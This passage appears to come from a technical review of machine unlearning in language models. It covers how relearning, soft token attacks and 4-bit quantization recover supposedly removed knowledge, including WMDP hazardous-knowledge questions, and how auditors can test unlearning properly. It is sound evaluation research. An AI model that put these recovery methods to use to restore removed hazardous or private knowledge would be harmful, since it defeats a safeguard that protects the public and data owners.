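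In a test on TOFU, researchers used gradient ascent to remove 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten invented authors from Phi-1.5, a small language model. They then picked one book by each author and trained the model on other pairs from the forget set, none of which mentioned that book's title. One author had supposedly written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model gave "Tensor Law" as the second title. After training on text that mentioned only the first book, it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again.

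When the original unlearning had been light, relearning recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder, and the success rate fell for every version of the model when relearning continued beyond about 40 steps. Hu and colleagues do not report a retain model, but one would hardly have changed the conclusion, because a model is very unlikely to guess the title of an invented book.

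They ran a similar test on Llama 2 with the character Hermione Granger. They tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books by training the model on alternative text, then trained it on passages from which every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" had been cut. The unlearned model had named the character who campaigns for house-elves as "Emily", and the retrained one named her as "Hermione Granger". This result is harder to interpret as a failure to undo particular training, because Llama 2 had very likely learned about the character before the researchers trained it on the books. Her name could therefore return even if the effects of that later training were completely gone. The result does count against a claim that unlearning had removed the model's knowledge of Harry Potter.

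To test relearning of hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues used public material. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found general articles related to them, and had a language model write background paragraphs, which they checked for direct answers to any test question. For the evaluation, they asked 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.67 and NPO lowered it to 1. Relearning raised the scores to 5.2 and 5.08, respectively.

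Some of that rise may not reflect hazardous knowledge. GPT-4 scored how relevant each answer was to the question, and in the printed example the unlearned model produced barely readable fragments. Training on any well-written text on a related subject could make the answers more fluent and raise their score. Multiple-choice accuracy has its own faults, but it is less sensitive to fluency.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had earlier made the separation between training and test facts more systematic. They split the knowledge to be forgotten into two parts, T and V, chosen so that knowing one tells a model as little as possible about the other. One of their datasets consists of twentieth-century events and their dates, where learning the year of one event hardly helps with the next. They unlearned both parts, trained the model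 on T only, and tested it on V. Their measure was the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after training on T) / (accuracy of the original model on V after the same training)

For knowledge the models had acquired in their original training, the rate was above 88% with every method tested. It stayed high even when unlearning was allowed to damage the model's other abilities, so the need to protect those abilities doesn't explain the failure.

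The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original model, so a high rate suggests that unlearning failed. The recovery ratio uses the retain model as its reference instead, and a high ratio suggests that unlearning worked. On multiple-choice questions, even a model with none of the knowledge has a recovery rate above zero, because it can guess. If the original model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, a model that only guesses gets 25% right and has a recovery rate of about 42%. Rates above 88% are well beyond what guessing could produce, but a rate of 50% would be hard to interpret without a retain model.

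Training on T can teach a model to answer questions again, including their format, without teaching it any of the facts in V. This training therefore exposes unlearning methods that leave the facts in place. A model that was merely made to refuse or pick options at random will score much higher on V afterward, whereas a model without the facts should stay near chance.

### How the settings change the result

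Even in a well-designed relearning test, the result can depend on choices that look like technical details. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues varied these choices for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, with a tenth of the authors as the forget set. The table gives extraction strength after training on the forget and retain sets together. FRP is their own method, described below. AdamW, SGD and Adagrad are optimizers, the rules that turn an error signal into changes to the weights. The learning rate sets the size of those changes.

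| Optimizer, learning rate, epochs | Retain model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, 0.000005, 1 epoch | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| AdamW, 0.00001, 1 epoch | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| AdamW, 0.00001, 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |
| AdamW, 0.0001, 1 epoch | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| SGD, 0.0001, 1 epoch | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
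| Adagrad, 0.0001, 1 epoch | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |

At the lowest learning rate, the RMU model passes because its score of 0.047 is below the retain model's. Doubling the rate raises the score to 0.461. At 0.0001 with AdamW, the score falls to 0.134, but only because the training damaged all the models, including the retain model. SGD at the same rate recovers nothing from any of them. An auditor who chose SGD would have passed a model from which Adagrad recovers most of the answers.

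Longer training brings the knowledge back under every method. After ten epochs, even the most resistant model in the table reached 0.752, but by then the retain model had started to learn the answers too. These figures give RMU a recovery ratio of about 0.02 after one epoch and 0.32 after ten. With enough training, both models would answer every question correctly and the ratio would approach 1, regardless of how much knowledge was left after unlearning. The test is therefore most informative at an intermediate length, when a model with suppressed knowledge has had time to recover it but a model without that knowledge has learned little.

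The training text matters at least as much as the optimizer. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 3.2 3B, after RMU had removed a tenth of the authors. Its extraction strength was 0.058 after one epoch of training on the retain set, 0.075 after one on the forget set, and 0.810 after one on both. The retain model, which had not previously been trained on those authors, scored 0.064, 0.075 and 0.075. The two models were indistinguishable on the first two tests, but after training on both sets the unlearned model could complete most of the answers about those authors.

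This is partly because training can only change weights that the training text uses. If a weight responds to forgotten content but not to the retain set, training on the retain set leaves it almost untouched. This doesn't explain why training on the forget set alone also recovered so little. The reason may be that the forget set is about a tenth the size of the combined set, so one epoch involves far fewer updates.

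An auditor also cannot rely on results for another model unlearned by the same method. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested two NPO versions of the 1B model, both with a tenth of the authors removed and with similar extraction strengths, 0.096 and 0.085. After the same training on both sets, one reached an extraction strength of 0.396 and the other only 0.137. A published claim that NPO does or does not resist relearning may hold only for the model the researchers tested.

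To avoid counting weak tests as passes, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues ignored every setting in which no unlearned model gained at least 0.10. An auditor with one model to test can similarly add a second control, a model whose knowledge is known to be only suppressed, such as a copy of the original model after light unlearning. If the training recovers nothing from that copy, it is too weak to test the model under audit.

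A model may also fail to recover because unlearning broke it. Ataee and Triantafillou ran relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. Relearning raised accuracy by 0.27 in the version unlearned with RMU and by 0.30 in the one unlearned with a variant of RMU. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B, after unlearning with gradient ascent, scored 0.243 on cybersecurity questions before relearning and 0.254 after it. Unlearning had also cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 0.586 to 0.247. All three scores after unlearning are about what guessing would give, so the model had lost far more than the forget set.

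But an auditor can't assume that a broken model has lost the knowledge for good. Gradient ascent on Llama 3.2 1B reduced TOFU's general usefulness score to zero and extraction strength to 0.033. One epoch of training on the retain set restored the usefulness score to 0.596, matching an intact model, and raised extraction strength to 0.392. The same training left the retain model's extraction strength at only 0.059. A tenth of the authors' profiles had apparently survived in the broken model, even though it could no longer answer anything.

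Relearning may also produce only a small gain because the model had forgotten little to begin with. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 0.583 to 0.562, and relearning did not raise it. The size of the gain means little unless the model scored low on the forget set and well on everything else before relearning.

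### When the test itself supplies the answer

The settings above can make a test too weak, but a test can also be so strong that every model fails it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that soft token attacks, a well-known technique, have this problem. Soft tokens are input vectors that need not correspond to any real word. The auditor attaches a few to a question and adjusts them step by step until the model produces the answer the auditor is looking for. The weights stay fixed, but the auditor needs access to them to calculate each adjustment.

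Earlier researchers had used soft token attacks to show that unlearned models still held their forget sets. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested whether the attack worked less well on models that had never had the knowledge. They ran it on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with seven unlearning methods, and counted how many soft tokens they needed to obtain TOFU's answers. For Llama 2, the average was 2.95 for the model trained on TOFU, between 3.06 and 3.40 for the unlearned versions, and 3.07 for the base model, which had never trained on TOFU's invented authors. Llama 3 gave similar figures, and no pair of models differed significantly.

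The counts in that comparison varied a lot from question to question, with standard deviations of about 3 or more, so it could have missed a modest difference between the models. In a second, more decisive experiment, they had the models output strings of random characters, which could not have been in any training data. A single soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, longer than any text in TOFU, and ten tokens produced more than 400, so the attack can evidently force a model to write something it has never encountered.

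An answer obtained by optimising soft tokens doesn't show that the model already contained it. At each step, the auditor adjusts the tokens to make that answer more probable, so information about the answer passes into the tokens. Chen, Xu and colleagues compare the technique to prompt-tuning, which trains a model through its input instead of its weights, except that here each set of tokens is used for only one question.

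Adding only a retain model would not make the test valid. The attack found no difference between the base model and the one trained on TOFU, even though the trained model certainly had the knowledge. The test therefore cannot show whether unlearning worked, but an auditor who found no difference between an unlearned model and the base model would naturally conclude that it had. The suppressed control also guards against this error.

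This criticism applies to only some relearning tests. If a test trains the model on the whole forget set and then asks the same questions, the training also supplies the answers, so only a difference from the retain model can count as evidence. Deeb and Roger's test, and Hu and colleagues' test with missing book titles, keep the target out of the training data. Siddiqui and colleagues used no forgotten examples, and their control stayed flat. In these cases, recovery is good evidence that the knowledge was in the weights all along.

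The purpose of the unlearning affects which result matters most. If the worry is misuse of a hazardous model, the test closest to that threat is to train the model on public background material, because a person who already has the whole forget set has little need for the model. After a privacy deletion, it would count as failure if training on the retain set alone recovered the deleted information, provided a retain model does not show the same gain.

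### Methods built to resist relearning

Researchers have responded to these results by designing unlearning methods that resist relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the more resistant image classifiers had weights that differed more overall from the original model's. They built methods that push the weights away from their original values, and these resisted relearning better than methods that act on outputs or activations.

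Chen, Hsieh and colleagues object that distance doesn't show which weights have changed. Random noise moves a model far from its starting point without making it forget anything. They compared the change in each weight with that weight's importance to the forget set and the retain set. Across 30 unlearned language models that still worked properly, this comparison had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge recovered, against −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction.

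Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) zeroes about 3% of the weights in certain layers, choosing those that matter for the forget set but little for the retain set. After FRP was used to unlearn a tenth of TOFU from Llama 3.2 1B, the model's extraction strength was 0.062, close to the retain model's 0.060. One epoch of training on the forget and retain sets raised it by 0.059. With RMU, extraction strength started at 0.056, and the same training raised it by 0.644.

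Those two models matched in how much they had forgotten, but the FRP model was less useful, scoring 0.408 on usefulness compared with 0.577 after RMU and 0.593 for the retain model. To allow for this, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also compared versions of both methods with usefulness scores of around 0.52. RMU models then gained between 0.279 and 0.486, depending on how many authors the researchers removed, and FRP models gained between 0.086 and 0.156. FRP still resisted relearning better, but its advantage fell from elevenfold in the first comparison to between twofold and fivefold.

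The result on hazardous knowledge is less impressive. FRP reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 0.583 to 0.429, and training on the retain set left it at 0.417. The forgetting lasted, but the model still scored far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and its MMLU score had dropped from 0.788 to 0.668. After RMU, the MMLU score was 0.782, but with retain-set training, accuracy on those cybersecurity questions rose from 0.479 back to 0.552.

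A different approach starts from the activations. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, broke down a model's activations on the forget set into separate directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many different texts share them. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes these directions, and relearning quickly changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction k that relearning undoes is approximately

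1 − exp(−c × σ_k² × t)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, t the number of training steps and c a constant. If c × σ_k² × t is 3, relearning undoes 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes only about 3% in the same number of steps.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before they compute what the model should unlearn, so that the change is concentrated in minor ones. They call this Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). MCU can be added to other methods, including MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the original ones, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of each weight update. They tested the combinations on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's design, training on 80% of the forget set and testing on the other 20%. The table shows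 their results for cybersecurity, in percent.

| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The last combination scores close to chance even after relearning and leaves general knowledge almost intact. It does even better on biology questions, where the score rises only from 22.8% to 26.4%. But much of the improvement comes from CIR, which on its own lowers the score after relearning from 55.8% to 37.2%. Adding MCU to CIR lowers it by another 5.6 points, while adding MCU to RMU alone lowers it by less than one point.

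The gap between the two accuracy columns exaggerates MCU's contribution. Adding MCU to CIR shrinks the gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that reduction comes from a higher score before relearning (25.9% instead of 20.2%). Since 20.2% is below chance, the model without MCU was probably avoiding correct answers to some extent, and training could raise its score just by stopping this avoidance. The scores after relearning give a fairer comparison.

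A model unlearned with another recent method, from *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), also relearned TOFU more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know. It still relearned TOFU faster than a model retrained without the forget set.

All of these results hold for a limited amount of training. By the formula above, training for a hundred times as many steps would undo a change just as thoroughly along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues argue, however, that in practice the training signal along such directions largely cancels out. They tested MCU mainly against further training and left open whether quantization would restore the knowledge.

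## Why can quantization bring back unlearned knowledge?

Quantization rounds a model's weights, and this alone can bring back unlearned knowledge, without any training. Developers quantize models mainly to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight (called full precision here) and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

### How rounding undoes a small change

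A number stored in N bits can take 2^N different values, which means 16 values at 4 bits and 256 at 8 bits. The simplest scheme spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a group, and rounds each weight to the nearest one:

Q(w) = w_min + Δ × round((w − w_min) / Δ), with Δ = (w_max − w_min) / (2^N − 1)

Δ is the spacing between neighbouring values. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.75 to 0.75. At 4 bits the spacing is 0.1, so the available values are −0.75, −0.65 and so on up to 0.75. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both numbers round to 0.35 and the change disappears. At 8 bits the spacing is about 0.006, so the old weight rounds to about 0.321 and the new one to about 0.338, and most of the change survives.

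Some small changes survive at 4 bits. A weight that moves from 0.29 to 0.31 crosses the boundary at 0.30, so its rounded value jumps from 0.25 to 0.35. *QUAIL* (2026) accordingly claims only that a change smaller than half the spacing will probably be lost. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, the chance of crossing one is the size of the change divided by the spacing, so a change of 0.02 with a spacing of 0.1 has a 20% chance. After rounding, the weights that cross have moved five times as far as unlearning moved them. The quantized model therefore keeps a sparse and noisy version of the edit, which may be why recovery is often partial.

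Unlearning methods are designed to change the weights only slightly, because large changes damage the model's other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001 for unlearning, whereas Llama 3 8B was originally trained with a peak of 0.0003. Training on the retain set at the same time also keeps the weights close to their original values.

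The resulting changes can be tiny compared with the spacing. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared the changes in Llama 3.1 8B with the spacing of NF4, a common 4-bit format whose 16 values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Across the existing methods they tested, the typical change was 47 to 828 times smaller than NF4's narrowest spacing. By the estimate above, only about 0.1% to 2% of the weights would round to a different value, so the quantized unlearned model is almost identical to the quantized original, which still has the knowledge.

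### Recovery on news articles and books

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE with two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter books. They unlearned the material with gradient ascent and with NPO, and ran each method three ways: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the models reproduced the rest of a passage from the books when given its opening.

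| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retain model | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Quantizing to 8 bits changed almost nothing. At 4 bits, three of the four unlearned models reproduced most of what the quantized original could, and they also regained their usefulness. For the model unlearned by gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, the score on questions about the retain set rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized original's 50.5. Rounding reversed both the forgetting and the side effects of unlearning, as expected if it erases most of the changes unlearning made to the weights.

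Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with methods that protect the retain set kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% appears to be relative to the quantized original model. In the example they highlight, the reported 89% matches the unlearned model's 4-bit score of 75.6 divided by the quantized original's 85.3, not by the full-precision original's 99.8. This is a fair way to test whether the unlearning survived quantization, because quantization alone makes the original model lose some of its memory. But it overstates how much of the target knowledge a user could get from the compressed model. Relative to the full-precision original, the verbatim and question-answering scores at 4 bits average about 62%.

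The question-answering scores are weaker evidence than the verbatim ones because they differ little between the original model, which was trained on the books, and the retain model, which was not. On questions about the books, the quantized original scored 36.8 and the quantized retain model scored 24.1. The four unlearned models in the table scored between 31.9 and 34.6 at 4 bits.

Gradient ascent alone seemed to resist quantization only because it had destroyed the model, which scored zero on the retain set as well. The RMU model also scored zero on the retain set at full precision, but 4-bit quantization raised that score to 41.8 and raised verbatim reproduction of the books from 14.2 to 50.5.

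GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, use a sample of general text to reduce the errors that rounding causes. On the news articles, they brought back about as much unlearned knowledge as plain rounding did.

The effect is smaller on some other benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of famous people, quantization raised the score on fill-in-the-blank questions from 46.1 to 64.6 after gradient ascent, but only from 46.2 to 48.9 after NPO. Sadhu and colleagues found that accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose by only a few percentage points, though they report the largest gain as 0.05 in one place and 0.07 in another. Methods that showed no recovery had mostly removed very little knowledge to begin with. Across a wider set of experiments, these methods had lowered accuracy on the forget set by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

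### Making the change large enough to survive

If small weight changes are the problem, larger ones should help. Zhang and colleagues propose SURE, which raises the learning rate tenfold and updates only the parts of the model that matter most to the forget set. Adding SURE to NPO with the prediction penalty reduced verbatim reproduction of the books at 4 bits from 70.9 to 16.1.

SURE also made the model less useful. In that same comparison, the retain-set score at 4 bits fell from 50.4 to 34.9. Adding SURE to gradient ascent with retain-set training lowered the full-precision model's score on a general trivia test from 6.7 to zero. SURE didn't always remove the knowledge. With NPO and the prediction penalty, the quantized model scored 36.9 on questions about the books with SURE and 34.2 without it, while the quantized original scored 36.8. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results depend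 heavily on the settings.

MANSU, a method by Sadhu and colleagues, enlarges the changes more selectively. It edits about 3% of the weights, in the layers that contribute most to the forget-set answers, then enlarges any change smaller than the spacing until it should alter the rounded value. On the biology questions, quantization lowered accuracy by another 0.04 instead of raising it. In theory every edit survives, but their code estimates the spacing only to within a factor of ten.

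Another option is to leave the original weights unchanged and train adapters, small added matrices that modify what each layer computes. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that this concentrates the change enough for it to survive 4-bit quantization. On the MUSE books, with NPO and retain-set training, adapters raised the quantized model's usefulness from 50.17 to 58.10. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that alters the model's internal representations. It reports no consistent recovery of unlearned knowledge at 4 or 8 bits on MUSE or WMDP, though the 4-bit models were somewhat less useful.

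Passing a quantization test is weak evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge, because a large weight change survives rounding whether it erases the knowledge or only blocks the answer. The evidence is especially weak if the method was designed to pass the test.

### DurableUn's conflicting results

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) compared seven unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, with a tenth of the fictitious authors in TOFU as the forget set. They used adapters for the unlearning and their own rounding formula to simulate quantization. The table shows accuracy on the forget set. SCRUB and SalUn are variants of the gradient approach, and AlphaEdit edits individual facts.

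| Method | Full precision | Simulated 8 bits | Simulated 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.262 |
| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.212 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.051 |
| GradDiff | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.151 |
| NPO | 0.636 | 0.000 | 0.613 |
| RMU | 0.580 | 0.000 | 0.559 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.555 |

Khan and Sohel conclude that 8-bit quantization is harmless and that 4-bit quantization brings knowledge back. Only four of the seven methods can support the second claim, because NPO, RMU and AlphaEdit had not unlearned the authors in the first place. The 8-bit results for those three also cast doubt on the first claim. NPO's accuracy, for example, fell from about 0.636 to zero. The simulated 8-bit rounding may have broken the models, because it used one global spacing, which a few very large weights could have made too coarse for all the others. The 4-bit version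 set the spacing separately for each row of weights.

Khan and Sohel got nearly the opposite result when they merged the adapters into the model and quantized it with real software, the widely used bitsandbytes library. With gradient ascent, forget-set accuracy rose from 0.070 at full precision to 0.110 at 8 bits, but fell to 0.014 at 4 bits. With GradDiff, it rose from 0.043 to 0.071 at 8 bits and fell to 0.003 at 4 bits. The recovery at 4 bits therefore appeared only in the simulation. Khan and Sohel say the simulated result applies to models that keep their adapters separate, but the adapters in the setup they describe run at 16 bits, so it is unclear which deployed system the simulation represents. The merged 4-bit models did not recover the forgotten knowledge, which fits the other evidence that edits made through adapters can survive quantization.

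They also explain recovery differently from Zhang and colleagues. In their account, rounding acts as noise that pushes the model out of a narrow region in which it fails on the forget set:

accuracy after rounding ≤ accuracy before rounding + κ × δ

Here κ is how steeply the forget-set error changes around the unlearned weights, and δ is the size of the rounding noise. This sets an upper limit on recovery but doesn't prove that recovery must happen, although Khan and Sohel later use it as if it did.

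Their main proposal is a score called Q-INT4, which is forget-set accuracy measured again after 4-bit quantization. They set the passing mark at 0.05 and ask researchers to report the average and spread over at least three training runs. Repetition is worthwhile because three runs of SalUn that differed only in their random starting point scored 0.051, 0.147 and 0.102, so a single run could have looked like a near pass or a clear failure.

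Q-INT4 is of little use without a measure of general ability. Khan and Sohel's unlearning method, which trains the model to fail on the forget set with both exact and rounded weights, passed Q-INT4 in all three runs with an average of 0.043. But the model also lost almost everything it was supposed to keep. Its accuracy on the retain set was 0.046, compared with 0.521 after gradient ascent.

### When probabilities rise but facts do not return

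Whether an auditor notices any recovery depends on the metric. Dorna and colleagues quantized their unlearned TOFU models to 4 bits and divided each metric's score before quantization by its score after, capping the ratio at 1. A lower ratio means a larger rise; for example, a rise from 0.06 to 0.10 would give 0.60. The ratio was 0.60 for answer probability and between 0.48 and 0.61 for the four forms of membership inference, but 0.93 for ROUGE and 0.95 for extraction strength.

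Quantization can make the correct name several times more probable without making it the model's first choice, in which case ROUGE and extraction strength stay the same. But quantization can also change text metrics a lot. Some of Zhang and colleagues' verbatim scores, which are based on ROUGE, rose by more than 60 points.

*Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning*, a 2026 blog post about a two-week student project, shows the same split between probabilities and text. The project used Llama 3.2 1B with a tenth of TOFU's authors removed, and measured recovery as

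(score after compression − score before) / (score of the original model − score before)

The score was the average probability of the correct answer. After NPO, 4-bit quantization raised it from 0.209 to 0.353. The original model scored 0.881, and the post reports the increase as 22% recovery. For SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and IdkDPO (which trains the model to say it doesn't know), recovery was at most 3% under any form of compression that left the model usable.

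The project also tested pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning a weight deletes both its original value and any change unlearning made to it. If unlearning made many of its changes in small weights, pruning could remove much of its effect while leaving most of the model's knowledge in place. With 20% of the weights set to zero, recovery after NPO reached 42%, almost twice as much as with quantization. With half or more set to zero, the models stopped working. A third form of compression, which replaces each weight matrix with a simpler approximation, badly damaged the models even at its mildest setting and recovered nothing.

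The student read the NPO model's answers to 20 forget-set questions after quantization and after pruning, and none contained the exact names, titles or awards the model was supposed to forget. This evidence is thin because it comes from one small model and unrepeated experiments. The NPO model was also a poor example of successful unlearning, since its starting score of 0.209 was well above the retain model's 0.116. The post incorrectly describes all three starting scores as at or below the retain model's.

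### How this differs from relearning

Training on the forget set can teach a model the material again, but quantization adds no information about that set. Plain rounding uses only the weights, and GPTQ and AWQ also use general text. If a quantized model can reproduce a page of a novel that the full-precision model could not, the full-precision weights must still have contained that page.

A retain model still helps to interpret gains after quantization, whether small or large. On questions about the MUSE news articles, Zhang and colleagues' retain model went from 33.1 to 36.0 after 4-bit quantization, although it had never trained on those articles. A rise of about three points in an unlearned model would therefore mean little. On questions about the books, the score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent with retain-set training rose from 2.9 to 33.7, but the quantized retain model scored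 24.1. Only the roughly ten points above the retain model's score suggest that the unlearned model still contained knowledge of the books. An auditor should also quantize the original model, because its score shows roughly how much the test could recover.

Quantization cannot replace relearning as a stress test, because it reverses only weight changes that are small compared with the spacing between quantization levels. When Khan and Sohel trained their gradient-ascent model for 50 steps on general instructions, forget-set accuracy reached 0.436, compared with 0.262 under simulated 4-bit quantization. For SCRUB, accuracy was higher after quantization (0.212) than after training (0.113).

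The two tests also represent different risks. Someone has to choose to train a model further, whereas quantization is a routine step before deployment. If a company removes a publisher's books from a model and releases it at full precision, a user who quantizes the model to fit on a laptop could unintentionally bring the text back.

The provider of a hosted model may already have quantized it. If the provider serves the model at 4 bits, an auditor can test the unlearning at that precision by running black-box metrics on the served version, without needing the weights. Scores from the developer's full-precision copy can't replace this test. The result applies only to the precision in use at the time, so a model that passes at 8 bits could still reveal the forgotten material if the provider later switches to 4.

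## How well do black-box metrics and stress tests predict each other?

Researchers have tested whether black-box metrics predict stress test results and vice versa, and so far neither predicts the other well enough to replace it. Both directions matter in practice. A developer who checks black-box metrics during development wants to know whether a model that passes would still pass after relearning or quantization. The operator of a hosted model may want to know whether prompts would also draw out the knowledge that returns under a stress test.

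### When a pass survives a stress test

Dorna and colleagues call a metric robust if a result showing successful unlearning still holds after a stress test. They started with about 400 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, produced with eight methods, and kept only those that were still useful enough to deploy and that passed the metric. The cut-off for passing was the one that had best separated their 60 models with known histories. Robustness therefore describes what happens to models after they pass the metric.

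The relearning test was one epoch of training on the forget set, scored with the recovery ratio (the retain model's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain). The quantization test stored the weights at 4 bits and compared the score before with the score after. Both results run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean that the pass held up better. Dorna and colleagues combine the relearning result R and the quantization result Q with a harmonic mean:

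robustness = 2RQ / (R + Q)

The harmonic mean of R and Q is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average would be. The truth ratio has an R of 0.43 and a Q of 0.92, so its harmonic mean is 0.59, while the ordinary average would be 0.68. A second harmonic mean combines robustness with faithfulness, because a metric that returned the same number for every model would be perfectly robust but useless.

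Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 unlearned models of the same size, also on TOFU, but changed the formulas. The capped ratios treat any fall in a score as perfect stability, and quantization can lower ROUGE just by making the model write worse. If m is the score before quantization and m′ the score after it, their version is

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 both give 0.67. The relearning formula compares the gains of the unlearned and retain models in the same way.

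| Metric | Quantization, Dorna and colleagues | Relearning, Dorna and colleagues | Quantization, Lee and colleagues | Relearning, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Exact memorization | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Truth ratio | 0.92 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Answer probability | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
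| ROUGE | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

If a metric has a low value in a relearning column, an auditor who sees a model pass it can infer little about how that model will do on a relearning test. The clearest case is the truth ratio, which was the best of the twelve metrics at telling models that had learned the facts from models that hadn't. Its R of 0.43 means that models that passed it gained roughly twice as much from relearning as the retain model did. Extraction strength scored highest of the twelve in both papers once faithfulness was included (0.85 and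 0.88), but its R of 0.68 implies that models that passed it gained about 50% more than the retain model.

Paraphrased probability has the highest relearning values in the table, but this is not a reason to prefer it, because its faithfulness is low. A metric that barely changes with whether a model has the knowledge will probably not change much when the model relearns it.

The two papers disagree most about membership inference after quantization. For LOSS, Dorna and colleagues report 0.48 and Lee and colleagues report 0.94. The new formula can explain only part of this difference. A score that doubles gets 0.50 under the old formula and 0.67 under the new one, so an average of 0.48 could become at most about 0.65. The rest probably comes from the models tested. Dorna and colleagues ran the quantization test only on models unlearned at a learning rate of 0.00001, because quantization undoes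 small weight changes most easily, whereas Lee and colleagues included some models unlearned at higher rates. The lower figure is therefore the more relevant warning for a developer who unlearns at a low rate.

Neither quantization formula uses a retain model, which makes some low values hard to interpret. Suppose aggressive unlearning pushes a model's membership-inference AUC down to 0.20 and quantization brings it back to 0.40. The old formula gives a score of 0.50, which suggests that knowledge has returned. But a model that never trained on the forget set would have an AUC of about 0.50, so quantization may only have moved the unlearned model closer to that baseline.

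Model selection also makes the metrics harder to compare with each other, because each of the twelve rows covers a different group of models, the ones that passed that row's metric. A metric with a strict cut-off may look robust because only the most thoroughly unlearned models pass it.

### Does a lower score mean a safer model?

A developer choosing between several unlearned models needs to know whether the one with the lowest score will also relearn the least, and can't tell this from an average over all the models that passed.

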